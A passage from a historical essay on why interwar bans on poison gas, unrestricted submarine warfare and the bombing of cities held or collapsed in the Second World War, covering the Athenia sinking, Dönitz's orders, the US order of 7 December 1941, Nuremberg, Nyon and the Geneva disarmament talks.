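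The evidence for German fear is weaker, because much of it comes from accounts that Speer, Hermann Göring and General Ochsner, the commander of the German chemical troops, gave to the victors after the war. Their explanation also fits the later years better than the early ones, since until about mid-1943 Germany was better placed than its enemies to attack cities with gas but did not. Overy points out that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities, so it cannot explain restraint over gas unless governments feared gas more than bombs.

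*Soldiers' dislike of gas* helps explain the restraint of the early years. Ochsner wrote that gas would have slowed the rapid advances on which Germany relied in 1941 and strained its overstretched supply lines. Legro sees this dislike as part of military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. In Britain, regular officers resented the chemists and special gas companies of the First World War, and the air force preferred explosives and incendiaries. Admiral King, who headed the US Navy, thought no gas was as effective as the same weight of high explosive. Legro's best evidence is that both armies played down incidents, such as the one at Jaslo, that they could have used as a pretext for using gas. But some officers, including Marshall and MacArthur, wanted to use it.

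*Poor preparation* is less convincing as a separate cause. No major power was ready to start a gas war in 1939. American planners later allowed for 32,000 tons of chemical weapons to reply to Japanese gas for just sixty days during an invasion, and their estimates for first use were four times as high. But the historian Ulf Schmidt disputes that such shortages restrained anyone. In *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), he finds that they would not have deterred the Allies if the military situation had required gas. Britain's conduct supports him, since it was most willing to break the ban in 1940, when its preparations were still at an early stage. Germany's stocks were also partly a matter of choice, as its factories averaged only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity. Bernstein adds in *Poison Gas*, a later reply to a reader, that Marshall and MacArthur did not seem worried by the practical problems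 in 1945.

*Moral stigma* mattered most when it influenced the person who decided whether to use gas. Roosevelt hated gas, and in June 1943 he declared that the United States would "under no circumstances" use it first. Planners expected him to reject any proposal for first use, so they seldom developed one. One historian whom SIPRI cites found that after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 the atmosphere in Washington "suddenly permitted consideration of chemical warfare". Admiral Leahy, chief of staff to both Roosevelt and Truman, also objected on moral grounds and reminded Marshall of the pledge. Churchill had no moral objection to gas. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, suspects that the great powers found gas more trouble than it was worth and then claimed moral credit for not using it. That may be true of many staff officers, but not of Roosevelt or Leahy.

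*The treaty itself* is the hardest cause to isolate because it worked through the others. It was seldom decisive by itself, though in 1944 British chiefs worried that using white phosphorus against troops might violate the Protocol and provoke Germany to use gas. It probably affected preparations more. In June 1922, after the Washington conference, the US War Department stopped offensive gas training, research and procurement, although the Washington treaty never came into force. Some of its officers later opposed ratifying the Geneva Protocol because they expected that nobody would fund preparations for a forbidden form of war. The ban therefore caused some of the unreadiness for gas warfare in 1939. Overy concludes that governments cited the law but had other motives for restraint, and that Britain and the United States might have ignored it if they had thought gas necessary.

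Fear and stigma also led governments to move the decision to use gas up the chain of command. An American order of 1934 had authorised gas from the start of any war unless a ratified treaty forbade it. Marshall cancelled this order in April 1942, and from that December only the president could authorise gas, even in retaliation. Germany kept no gas weapons outside its borders, so that a desperate local commander could not use them. Japan withdrew its forward stocks in the summer of 1944 for the same reason. Governments thus backed a promise about use with rules on who could give the order and where the weapons were kept. Proposals to require a named human to authorise certain actions by an AI system are similar.

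### Enemies who could not reply

| Who might have used gas | Against whom | Could the enemy reply with gas? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopia | No | Used |
| Japan, from the late 1930s | China | Hardly at all | Used |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States | Yes | Not used |
| Britain, 1940 and 1944 | Germany | Yes | Considered, not used |
| Japan, 1944 | United States | Yes | Army asked; General Tojo refused |
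| United States, 1945 | Japan | Very little | Considered, not used |

In every case where a state used gas as a policy, including Spain's war in Morocco in the 1920s, the enemy had little or no means of retaliating with gas. Japan is the clearest example, because the same army used gas against China and held back against the United States. Prejudice may have made it easier to use gas on such enemies. In 1919 Churchill wrote that he was strongly in favour of using gas against "uncivilised tribes", though he added that it need not be the deadliest kind.

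A weaker state could in principle rely on an ally to retaliate for it. In May 1942 Churchill promised the Soviet Union that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas against it, although his chiefs of staff worried that they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had done so. Roosevelt made a similar promise to China but did not carry it out. Ethiopia had even less protection. When reports in late 1940 suggested that Italy was preparing to use gas there again, the British commander in the Middle East proposed threatening to retaliate. The War Office refused and ordered that nobody publicise any Italian use of gas.

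The promises covered only members of the alliance. In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small group with little support among Jewish organisations, asked the American service chiefs to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. According to Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*, the chiefs' advisers expected that the threat would not stop the killing and that carrying it out would start a general gas war. The chiefs replied only that the matter was not within their "cognizance". The military argument was serious, but Moon thinks the request would have failed anyway, because the Jews of Europe had no government and no place in the alliance.

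The American decision not to use gas against Japan in 1945 is the important exception to the pattern. The United States had made about eighteen times as much gas as Japan, controlled the air and had no treaty obligation. Planners worried that Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but they expected any retaliation to be limited. Roosevelt's pledge, Leahy's opposition, public unease and the air force's preference for ordinary bombing also counted against gas. The restraint was fragile, however. Bernstein thinks Truman might have approved the use of gas if the war had continued into the winter and American deaths had mounted.

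## Why did the submarine rules collapse?

The United States had twice agreed to keep its submarines within the prize rules but had not ratified the Geneva Protocol on gas. Yet in the war against Japan it held back its gas and dropped the submarine rules on the first day. Germany had accepted both rules. It kept its gas in store but loosened its submarine orders step by step in the first five months of the war. Formal acceptance of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a government obeyed it. Much of the difference lay in how much a government had to give up to obey.

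### The cost of obeying Article 22

Article 22 of the London treaty of 1930 required a submarine to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in "a place of safety" before sinking the ship, and lifeboats usually did not count. In his wartime comment *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, the American jurist George Grafton Wilson took the phrase to mean that passengers and crew should face no more danger than before the sinking. He doubted that the submarine itself would qualify.

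Germany was the first state outside the treaty to accept the rule through the protocol of November 1936. By Wilson's count, 34 more states accepted it within a year or two, including every maritime power that fought in the Second World War.

A cruiser could follow the rules without much trouble, but a submarine could not. To order a ship to stop, it had to surface and lose the concealment that was its main protection. It then had to stay close while its men checked the ship's papers, which gave the merchant crew time to radio for warships or aircraft. If the ship was a lawful target, the submarine had no room to take on the people aboard before sinking it. Lord Lee, the head of the British Admiralty, had told the Washington conference in 1921 that submarines could not rescue even women and children from sinking ships. Unless land or another vessel was near, the commander had to let the ship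 go or spare some of his own small crew to sail it to port.

Submarines could follow the prize rules in favourable conditions. In October 1916 the German submarine U-53 stopped and sank several merchant ships within sight of the American coast. The Strategist's *100 years after the Great War arrived on America's doorstep* (2016) notes that passengers and crews left their ships first and nobody died. But the United States was then neutral, and the shore was close. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, prize rules made submarines a very inefficient way to attack trade in the waters where Germany most needed results.

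Guns on merchant ships made it even more dangerous for submarines to obey the rules, because a surfaced submarine was fragile. The United States had conceded in 1916 that arming merchant ships put submarines under restrictions that "did not seem just or reasonable". Yet the negotiators never settled whether an armed merchant ship kept its protection. Mallison, in *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, recounts that the Italian delegate at Washington, Senator Schanzer, asked for a definition of "merchant craft". Elihu Root, who had proposed the rules, answered that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only confuse it. Schanzer then put on record that Italy took the term to mean unarmed ships. The naval treaty from the same conference allowed owners to strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to carry guns in war. Article 22 did not define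 a merchant ship either.

Several governments had doubted that any rule on use would be enough. In 1921 Britain offered to scrap its whole submarine fleet, about 100 vessels, if the other powers did the same. France, Italy, Japan and the United States refused. France argued that submarines were the weapon that countries without a large navy could afford. By 1930 the United States supported abolition. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, warned the London conference that navies with submarines would feel a strong, "perhaps irresistible temptation" to use them in whatever way worked best at the moment. France, Japan and Italy again refused to give them up, Italy because the other powers would not all agree. The powers adopted Article 22 after failing to agree to ban submarines, and at least one of the governments that signed it had predicted how it would break down.

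The US Navy concluded in its submarine doctrine of April 1939 that, under the London rules, submarines could not be used effectively against merchant ships "without running undue risk of destruction". Commanders were to attack only convoys and enemy ships that they had positively identified as armed, unless they were ordered to make unrestricted attacks "as a last resort". So the Navy planned to obey the rules by leaving most merchant ships alone.

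### The *Athenia* and the German orders

At first, Hitler wanted Germany to follow the rule. Unrestricted submarine warfare had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with America. German submarines, known as U-boats, sailed in August 1939 with orders to follow the prize rules. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, repeated the order by radio on 3 September, the day Britain declared war.

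That evening U-30, under Joseph Lemp, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* about 250 miles north-west of Ireland. Of those on board, 112 died and 1,088 reached the lifeboats. Lemp said he had taken the liner for an armed auxiliary cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that it was neither zigzagging nor unlit. The evening was clear, and U-30 came close enough for its crew to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Legro does not think Lemp set out to sink a passenger ship. He instead blames the submarine force, which had trained its captains to attack and never miss a chance, and had explained the prize rules to them only on the eve of war.

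Britain took the sinking of the *Athenia* as deliberate and brought in protective measures, some of which Legro thinks broke the spirit of the protocol, if not its letter. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for fewer restrictions. The sinking was one captain's mistake, and it probably sped up a process that would have begun anyway. The Admiralty's 1938 handbook for the merchant navy already provided for arming ships. When war came, the Admiralty armed merchant vessels, gave many of them escorts and told them to report any submarine they saw, which made their radios part of the navy's warning system.

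Dönitz first authorised attacks on ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios on sighting a submarine. The later steps appear in the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, the Allied court that tried Germany's leaders after the war. The French history website PHDN reproduces the text.

| Date | Who acted | Order or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Germany | Attack all ships, neutrals included, that sail without lights at night in the English Channel |
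| 1 October 1939 | Britain | Merchant ships have orders to ram U-boats if possible |
| 17 October 1939 | Germany | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| 24 November 1939 | Germany | Neutral ships can no longer count on safety around the British Isles and the French coast |
| 1 January 1940 | Germany | Attack all Greek ships in a zone around the British Isles, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
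| 6 January 1940 | Germany | Use weapons without restriction against all ships in a defined area of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | Germany | Sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever Germany could pretend that they had hit mines |
| 8 May 1940 | Britain | Sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway |

The rule lost its force gradually. As late as January 1940 German commanders wanted to be able to blame mines for sinkings, which suggests that they still expected a confirmed breach to harm Germany. Their order of 18 January exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. Greece was also neutral, but it could do Germany far less harm than any of those four countries. The United States had already barred its own ships from the zone where U-boats could attack Greek ones. That ban helped to prevent the kind of incident that had drawn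 America into the previous war, but it also left Germany free to attack other countries' ships there.

Germany's early breaches of the rule gained it little beyond some easier sinkings. It was not about to win the war at sea with 26 ocean-going U-boats, of which about a third could be on station at any time. Dönitz thought he needed 300. Britain waited until the spring of 1940 before attacking German merchant ships without restriction. Before that, Legro notes, a British submarine let a German liner pass despite strong reasons to torpedo it. He attributes the difference between the two countries to military culture, since the Royal Navy saw little value in submarine attacks on trade. Britain also depended on merchant shipping for its survival, so it had more to gain than Germany from a rule that protected merchant ships.

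### The American order of 7 December 1941

In 1921 an advisory committee to the American delegation assured the Washington conference that the United States would never want its navy to wage unlimited submarine warfare. The committee thought the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried. Twenty years later, the navy ordered unlimited submarine warfare about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell on Hawaii.

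The historian Joel Holwitt traces the decision in a chapter of *Commerce Raiding* (Elleman and Paine, eds., US Naval War College, 2013). The navy had always planned to defeat Japan by cutting off its imports, but it meant to do this with surface ships, which would stop and search merchant vessels in the traditional way. Submarines were to scout for the battle fleet and attack enemy warships. In January 1936 the fleet's commander, Admiral Joseph Reeves, wrote that no submarines would operate against Japanese trade routes early in a war. Some submarine captains believed they could be hunted down as pirates if they broke Article 22.

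The plan changed because the strategy changed. In November 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, proposed that in a war with both Germany and Japan the United States should defeat Germany first and meanwhile hold Japan back, mainly by economic blockade. A surface blockade required control of the western Pacific, and the navy no longer had enough ships to spare for that. Only submarines could reach Japan's merchant ships, and they were unlikely to survive if they surfaced to search each one.

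A new war plan in December 1940 provided for "strategical areas" from which the navy would exclude merchant ships, with the stated aim of keeping them out of danger and stopping them from reporting on the fleet. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, saw another use for the areas. He wrote to Stark in January 1941 that the possibilities would be great if his submarines could wage "unrestricted" war, though he would keep to the existing instructions unless told otherwise. Stark replied that the legal question was unlikely to arise, since any shipping within Hart's reach would probably be under Japanese naval control. During 1941 the Naval War College recommended war zones instead of a formal blockade. By September Stark's chief planner was writing that the strategical areas would be zones for unrestricted warfare, which the navy would declare as soon as war broke out.

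On 27 November Stark began sending the fleets preparatory orders, including one that authorized Hart to wage unrestricted submarine and air warfare if formal war came. At 5.52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December, after telling President Roosevelt of the attack, Stark sent the general order: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare."

Doughty (2016), in a review of Holwitt's book, reports that Japan had attacked civilian merchant ships first. The planning had begun a year earlier, so those attacks cannot have been the reason for the order, though they may have made it easier to defend. Stark's argument about naval control was also convenient. It might have justified attacks on ships that carried troops or military supplies, but his order covered every Japanese merchant vessel. His political judgment was sounder. Germany's campaign in the First World War had caused a backlash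 because it killed neutrals. The United States, the most powerful neutral in 1939, was now giving the order itself, and Stark expected little or no neutral shipping in Japanese waters.

The legal change took an afternoon, but the navy needed nearly two years to make full use of it. Its torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and the navy did not fully correct these faults until October 1943. Many commanders had also learned cautious tactics in peacetime. By the end of 1942, American submarines had sunk 180 Japanese ships, about as many as U-boats sank in two months of that year. American submarines sank 603 ships in 1944. By the end of the war they had destroyed nearly 4.8 million tons of merchant shipping, compared with the 6.3 million tons Japan had at the start.

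Most of the suffering came on land. Japanese soldiers on cut-off islands starved, and by 1945 the authorities in Osaka were advising people to eat acorns, grasshoppers and sawdust. Historians disagree about whether the submarines alone could have forced a surrender. Holwitt thinks not, but he judges the campaign essential to the victory. Germany had used submarines for a marginal gain in the first months of its war, but the United States had found that the submarine attacks Article 22 forbade were its best available way to damage Japan. The article offered it nothing comparable in return for giving them up.

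### Japan's different priorities

Japan depended on imports by sea as heavily as Britain did and might have had the most to gain from the rule. Its submarines mostly left Allied merchant shipping alone, but the protocol does not seem to have been the reason. The Japanese navy expected to win by destroying the enemy's fleet in a decisive battle and wanted its submarines for that battle. According to an account on ibiblio, an online archive, even the midget submarines sent to Pearl Harbor were originally designed for decisive battles on the open sea.

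The historian Ken-ichi Arakawa, also writing in the volume by Elleman and Paine, thinks Japan's only real chance of victory was probably in 1942, if it had given more weight to destroying Allied supply lines. The evidence that Japanese doctrine neglected attacks on merchant ships is indirect. The navy largely ignored the protection of Japan's own merchant ships and did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944, so it is unlikely to have made sinking the enemy's a priority. American submariners had also trained to fight warships before they turned to merchant ships, so such a doctrine could change quickly once planners wanted something else.

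### What the Nuremberg tribunal decided about Dönitz

The prosecution accused Dönitz of waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 protocol from the first day of the war, and of using false references to international law to conceal it. Dönitz answered that the navy had always stayed within the law. PHDN's text of the judgment records his claim that Germany's prize regulations copied the protocol almost word for word. The tribunal reached a different conclusion on each part of the charge.

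The Nuremberg judges would not hold Dönitz guilty for his submarine warfare against armed British merchant ships. They cited the ships' guns, escorts and position reports, and the order to ram submarines. They limited their decision to "the actual circumstances of this case", so they did not rule that every armed merchant ship loses its protection. Still, the decision came close to the reading that Schanzer had put on record in Washington.

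Dönitz broke the protocol in his treatment of neutral ships in declared zones. Both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and the governments that wrote the interwar rules knew this but made no exception for the zones.

The prosecution alleged that Dönitz had ordered his crews to kill shipwrecked survivors, citing an order of 1939 and the *Laconia* order of 1942. The judges found both orders ambiguous and deserving of "the strongest censure", but ruled that the evidence did not prove the charge with enough certainty. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, the *Laconia* order followed an Allied air attack on a U-boat that had broadcast an appeal to respect its rescue work.

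Dönitz had ordered his commanders not to carry out the rescue provisions, and the tribunal found that this was also a violation. His lawyers argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true, but under the protocol a commander who could not rescue the crew could not sink the ship, and had to let it "pass harmless before his periscope". The tribunal thus applied Article 22 as written, even where that meant a submarine could not lawfully attack.

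Dönitz's counsel had also sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. The lawyer hoped to show that the Americans had interpreted the rules as the Germans had, and that the German campaign was therefore legal. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The tribunal did not accept that this made the German breaches lawful. But in view of all the facts, particularly Nimitz's evidence and the British order for the Skagerrak, Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of submarine law (PHDN).

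The tribunal acquitted Dönitz of conspiracy to wage aggressive war (Count One) and convicted him of crimes against peace (Count Two) and war crimes (Count Three). His breaches of the protocol were part of a conviction but added nothing to his sentence. Root had wanted to try such offenders as pirates, but when a court tried one, the victors' own conduct made punishment hard to justify. In a 2009 interview, *Joel Ira Holwitt on "Execute Against Japan"*, Holwitt points out that no later treaty has replaced the protocol and that it is technically still in force.

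### The Nyon patrols of 1937

Two years before the *Athenia*, Britain and France had enforced the same rule with some success. During the Spanish Civil War, Italy supported General Franco's Nationalists, while the Soviet Union shipped arms to the Republican government. In August 1937 Mussolini ordered a secret campaign to cut the Soviet supply route through the Mediterranean. The naval historian Willard Frank, in another chapter of the collection by Elleman and Paine, counts 52 submarines, 43 surface warships and squadrons of aircraft in the campaign between 5 August and 5 September. They made fifty attacks, sank twelve ships and captured two.

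Italy denied responsibility, but not convincingly. The submarine that sank the *Ciudad de Cádiz* in the Aegean had "C-3" painted on its tower, the name of a Spanish submarine supposed to have defected to Franco. But the lettering was in the Italian style, and the submarine had two deck guns, while the real C-3 had one. Survivors' sketches matched the Italian submarine *Ferraris*. On 31 August another Italian submarine fired at the British destroyer *Havock* by mistake and briefly surfaced in full view of the destroyer's crew. British codebreakers could confirm that Italy was responsible, though not which submarines had made the attacks.

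Nine governments met at Nyon, near Geneva, on 10 September and agreed on a response within two days. They signed it on 14 September. Italy and Germany had declined to come, which removed the likeliest sources of delay. The arrangement invoked the submarine rules of 1930 and 1936 and gave them the following means of enforcement:

- British and French warships would patrol the main shipping routes, each navy in its assigned zones.
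- Merchant ships would keep to those routes.
- The patrols could hunt down and destroy any submerged submarine they found near the scene of an attack.

The delegates described the attackers as pirates of unknown nationality. This was legally strained, because piracy is a crime by private individuals and everyone knew a state was behind the attacks. But it let the patrols threaten Italian submarines without accusing Italy, and it let Mussolini stop the attacks without admitting to them. Three days later the powers extended the scheme to surface ships and aircraft. At the end of the month they let Italy join the patrols, which drew widespread sarcasm.

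The indiscriminate attacks ended, but the patrols cannot have stopped them, because Mussolini had called off his forces before the conference met, when he saw that Britain and France were preparing to act. The patrols lasted until the civil war ended eighteen months later, and at most they discouraged him from starting again. He also had less reason to, because by October the Soviet Union had stopped sending military aid through the Mediterranean. Some violence at sea continued. Italy later sent more submarines to Spain under much stricter orders, and in October Nationalist warships destroyed a Republican arms ship off Algeria. Frank calls Nyon an operational success but a strategic failure, because he thinks it helped push Stalin away from the Western powers and Hitler towards an earlier war.

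In enforcing the Nyon Agreement of 1937, Britain and France had advantages that were gone by 1939. They were not at war with Italy, so they could offer peace at sea if its submarines obeyed the rules. They had the stronger navies in the area, and they could punish a breach by sinking the submarine responsible, without attacking merchant ships themselves. Italy wanted to weaken the Spanish Republic, but not enough to fight a naval war with both countries. Once Britain and Germany were at war, the threat of being sunk no longer gave U-boat captains a reason to follow the prize rules, because the Royal Navy would hunt them either way. A captain who surfaced to obey the rules was also easier to find.

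## Why was the bombing of cities never brought under a treaty?

Governments accepted the submarine rules and then broke them, but they never accepted a treaty on bombing. They tried twice to agree on one, first with the rules jurists drafted at The Hague in 1922–23 and then at the Geneva disarmament conference. When war came in 1939, the only restraints on bombers were an exchange of conditional promises and the orders each government gave its own air force.

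### The Hague draft of 1923

Before the First World War, the law on bombardment depended on whether a place was defended. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns. This test made little sense for aircraft, because troops and trenches around a town could not keep bombers out, and a town with no soldiers might contain an arms factory. *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, by Gray, recounts that British staff officers found that both sides had been unsure during the war what counted as a defended town. Gray is a retired air commodore who defends the legitimacy of British bombing, but he draws heavily on official files.

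The jurists at The Hague instead restricted what an attacker could target. Their draft, the second part of the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), allowed bombing only of a *military objective*, a target whose destruction would bring "an obvious military advantage". The permitted targets were military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes.

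Air forces could bomb a town near a land battle if they had good reason to think that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Elsewhere, they could not target a town itself, and they could not attack a factory or railway if that required indiscriminate bombing of the population. A state that broke these rules owed compensation.

The final text was a compromise. The Dutch and Japanese delegations wanted to forbid all bombing of towns away from the land battle. The Italians would have allowed attacks on military targets in those towns only if no civilian came to harm, while the Americans would have allowed them whenever the target was important enough. The British supplied the term "military objective", but the Americans preferred a list of targets because they thought the general term left too much to individual commanders. The final text contains both the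 term and a list.

No state ratified the rules. According to Gray, France, the Netherlands and Britain were particularly opposed, and governments did not want to restrict a largely untested weapon that clearly had great potential. That explanation fits Britain and France better than the Netherlands, which had asked for a stricter rule. By contrast, armies had used gas for more than three years, and many officers had come to dislike it.

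The draft still influenced the Royal Air Force (RAF). J. M. Spaight, a jurist and Air Ministry official in the British delegation, explained it in *Air Power and War Rights* (1924), which the RAF recommended to candidates for its staff college. Spaight wanted rules to regulate bombing and thought civilised states would probably keep them, but he did not expect the rules to spare cities altogether. "The cities will be bombed," he wrote, "whatever rule is laid down."

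### A complete ban at Geneva

By the time the Geneva conference opened in February 1932, many people in Britain expected a future war to begin with a "knock-out blow", a massive air attack on cities that would break civilian morale within days or weeks. In the best-known expression of this fear, Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader in the coalition government, told the Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". He thought the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces British proposals for preventing a knock-out blow.

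In May 1932 Baldwin suggested to the Cabinet that all countries scrap their military and naval aircraft. His colleagues were impressed, but the French rejected the idea when the prime minister raised it informally. The Air Ministry also objected. It was willing to forbid all air attacks on civilian populations, but it wanted rules on when air forces could bomb rather than a complete ban on bombing, which it expected them to ignore once war began. Sir John Salmond, the head of the RAF, pointed out that governments had already renounced war itself in a written pact.

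On 23 July 1932 the conference adopted a resolution that prohibited air attacks on civilians absolutely. It would also abolish all bombing between the parties, but only if they agreed on limits for military aircraft and controls on civil ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga, advising the conference on how to proceed, argued in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) that the protection of civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless governments either confined bombing to military objectives or gave it up.

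In 1932 delegates made the ban on bombing depend on controls on aircraft, whereas in 1925 they had banned the use of gas after failing to agree on controls over the trade in it.

The British plan of March 1933 removed that condition. Under Article 34 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), the parties would give up aerial bombing except to police some remote territories. Other articles capped air forces, at 500 aircraft each for the largest powers, and banned most military aeroplanes weighing more than three tons unladen. A party that went to war could suspend the caps but not the ban on bombing, which also had no expiry date. The same was true of the submarine rules and the ban on gas. Britain evidently expected the limits on quantity to lapse in wartime and the limits on use to remain.

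### The exception for police bombing

Britain wanted the exception because it used bombers to control parts of its empire. The RAF took over policing Iraq in October 1922, two months before the jurists met at The Hague, and its operations manual that year had a chapter on using aircraft against "an uncivilised enemy". Aircraft were cheaper than garrisons, and in June 1933 the Conservative MP Harold Balfour called them the only economical means of meeting Britain's treaty obligations in some territories (Hansard, 1933).

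The exception for remote regions drew strong objections when the conference debated the article on 27 May 1933, according to *Pessimism Grows* (*Auckland Star*, 1933). Speakers asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy fruits of civilisation that places nearer the capital would have to do without. Wellington Koo described what China had suffered from foreign air raids. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, said the ban had to be "absolute, unqualified and universal", because its strength lay in a growing belief that bombing was a crime, which any exception would weaken. Anthony Eden answered for Britain that bombing spared the lives of troops, that a warning was usually enough and that Britain would name the regions concerned.

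The article passed its first reading despite the objections. A year later the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that he did not think the exception created "any difficulty at all" (Hansard). He had an interest in saying so, but the exception probably did not defeat the ban by itself. It did weaken the case for the ban, as Wilson had warned, and it gave Britain a reason to keep bombers and trained crews. Other governments would have had to trust Britain not to use them nearer home.

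### Airliners as bombers

Controlling civil aviation was harder. Any aircraft that could carry passengers a long way could also carry bombs, so delegates faced the same dual-use difficulty that had defeated the export ban on gas. The danger also grew as disarmament advanced, because if every government scrapped its bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest bombing force.

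The fear had a basis in real plans. In 1922 Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, who had recently represented Britain on air questions at Geneva, urged the government to subsidise airlines so that they could supply a huge bomber fleet in wartime. Article 9 of the Hague draft would have allowed a state at war to turn civil aircraft into military ones, as long as it did so on its own territory.

The British draft of 1933 relied on registration and inspection. Governments would bar manufacturers from designing civil aircraft for war or making them easy to fit with military equipment. Governments would also report every civil aircraft to the League of Nations, with extra details for heavy ones, and let League inspectors examine them at any reasonable time. Inspectors could have found a bomb rack already fitted to an aircraft, but a government could still have fitted one on the first day of a war.

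More ambitious schemes would have taken aircraft away from governments. France and Spain presented plans for international control to the conference. In Britain, a committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin proposed a single corporation, World Airways, that would own every aircraft and aerodrome and recruit no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Philip Noel Baker, a former professor of international relations, proposed in 1934 that the League have its own air force of about a thousand fighters to protect Europe against converted airliners. He estimated the cost at £20 million a year, about a fifth of what European countries spent on their air forces.

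Holman shows that such ideas appealed widely across British politics, but they required more trust between governments than the ban itself did. Spaight thought that an international air force would have to wait until Europe had formed a federation. Harold Balfour refused to give up Britain's right to develop its airlines in its own way. Noel Baker's plan was meant to prevent the bombing of cities, but if an aggressor kept bombing them, the League would, as a last resort, send other countries' airliners to bomb the aggressor's cities.

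The conference never had to choose among these schemes. Germany demanded equal treatment, and France wanted to test German good faith before disarming. The British draft allowed France 500 military aircraft and listed none for Germany, which the Versailles treaty already barred from having them. Germany walked out on 14 October 1933, and by May 1934 the conference had still not returned to the air articles in detail. Delegates had put the ban on gas into a separate agreement, but nobody did the same for the ban on bombing, so it failed with the rest of the draft.

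### Promises in place of a treaty

In 1938, after air raids on cities in Spain and China, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, acknowledged that no agreed international code governed air warfare. He said Britain nevertheless accepted three principles from the law of land and sea war. Air forces must not deliberately attack civilians, must aim at military objectives they could identify, and must take reasonable care to spare civilians nearby.

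The head of the RAF's Bomber Command asked that August what this meant for German aircraft factories, since some bombs were bound to fall on the people around them. The Air Council, which governed the RAF, replied that at the start of a war he should attack only what was "manifestly and unmistakably military on the narrowest interpretation". It wanted to keep the sympathy of neutral countries and give Germany no genuine pretext for retaliating. Sir Cyril Newall, by then head of the RAF, wrote that Britain could not be the first "to take the gloves off", though he did not expect the restriction to last.

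On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt appealed to the European powers not to bomb "civilian populations or unfortified cities", provided their opponents also refrained. Britain, France, Poland and Germany accepted on that condition. As with the Geneva Protocol and its usual reservations, a breach by one side would release the other. But nobody was responsible for deciding whether a breach had occurred, and by specifying "unfortified" cities, Roosevelt had returned to the test that the jurists abandoned in 1923.

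Restraint also suited Britain. Gray quotes the official historians of the bombing campaign, who call Bomber Command in those months "small, ill equipped and ineffective". If Germany kept to military targets, Britain planned to attack German warships, drop leaflets and save its bombers for later.

### From Warsaw to whole cities

Some of the events that followed were accidents, but most of the important steps were decisions.

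| Date | Event | Decision or accident? |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany bombs Warsaw during the siege | Decision |
| 14 May 1940 | German bombers destroy the centre of Rotterdam during surrender talks | A planned raid, but a signal to call it off reached only some crews |
| 15 May 1940 | The British Cabinet allows raids on industry in Germany | Decision |
| 24 August 1940 | German bombs fall on central London | Accident |
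| 25 August 1940 | The RAF raids Berlin | Decision, in reply |
| 7 September 1940 | Germany begins mass raids on London | Decision |
| October 1940 | Bomber Command receives orders to cause heavy destruction in large towns | Decision |
| July 1941 | German civilian morale becomes one of its two main targets | Decision |
| 14 February 1942 | Civilian morale becomes its "primary object" | Decision |

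Warsaw was a defended city under siege, so Germany could argue that the bombing was lawful even under the Hague draft, which allowed more bombing near a land battle. British officers disagreed about the implications of the bombing. By 7 September John Slessor, the Air Ministry's director of plans, was already examining whether Germany had set a precedent for unrestricted attack. Some weeks later Newall telegraphed the British air commander in France that German action in Poland had released Britain from its promise to Roosevelt, and that the RAF would now act on expediency alone. But government policy did not change. Chamberlain thought the war might fizzle out and wanted to be able to blame Germany if the bombing of cities began.

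*The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, identifies the Cabinet's decision of May 1940 as the point at which Britain crossed the last clear line. The Cabinet acted because of how it interpreted the German attack on Rotterdam, and because that attack came at the worst moment of the military crisis in the west. Bomber Command could now attack targets that were not purely military but were "as closely related as possible" to those that were. Sallagar thinks that ministers did not grasp how serious the step was and believed they could stop whenever they chose. On 4 June, new instructions required the RAF to interpret "military" in the broadest sense.

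German crews bombed London on 24 August because they got lost while looking for industrial targets outside the centre. Hitler had not authorised them to attack the city. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night. Hitler then presented the mass raids on London as retaliation, and some historians have accepted that explanation.

Sallagar calls this excuse spurious and thinks that the assault would have come anyway. Hitler had no moral objection to it. He had held back for a year because his air force lacked bases close enough to Britain until France fell, and because he then hoped to frighten the British into a settlement. He had publicly threatened an invasion that he did not dare to launch, and destroying London would damage his prestige less than cancelling the invasion. Sallagar relied mainly on secondary works, and nobody can be sure what Hitler would have done without the raids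 on Berlin. Still, the accident explains the timing of the attack on London better than it explains the decision to make it.

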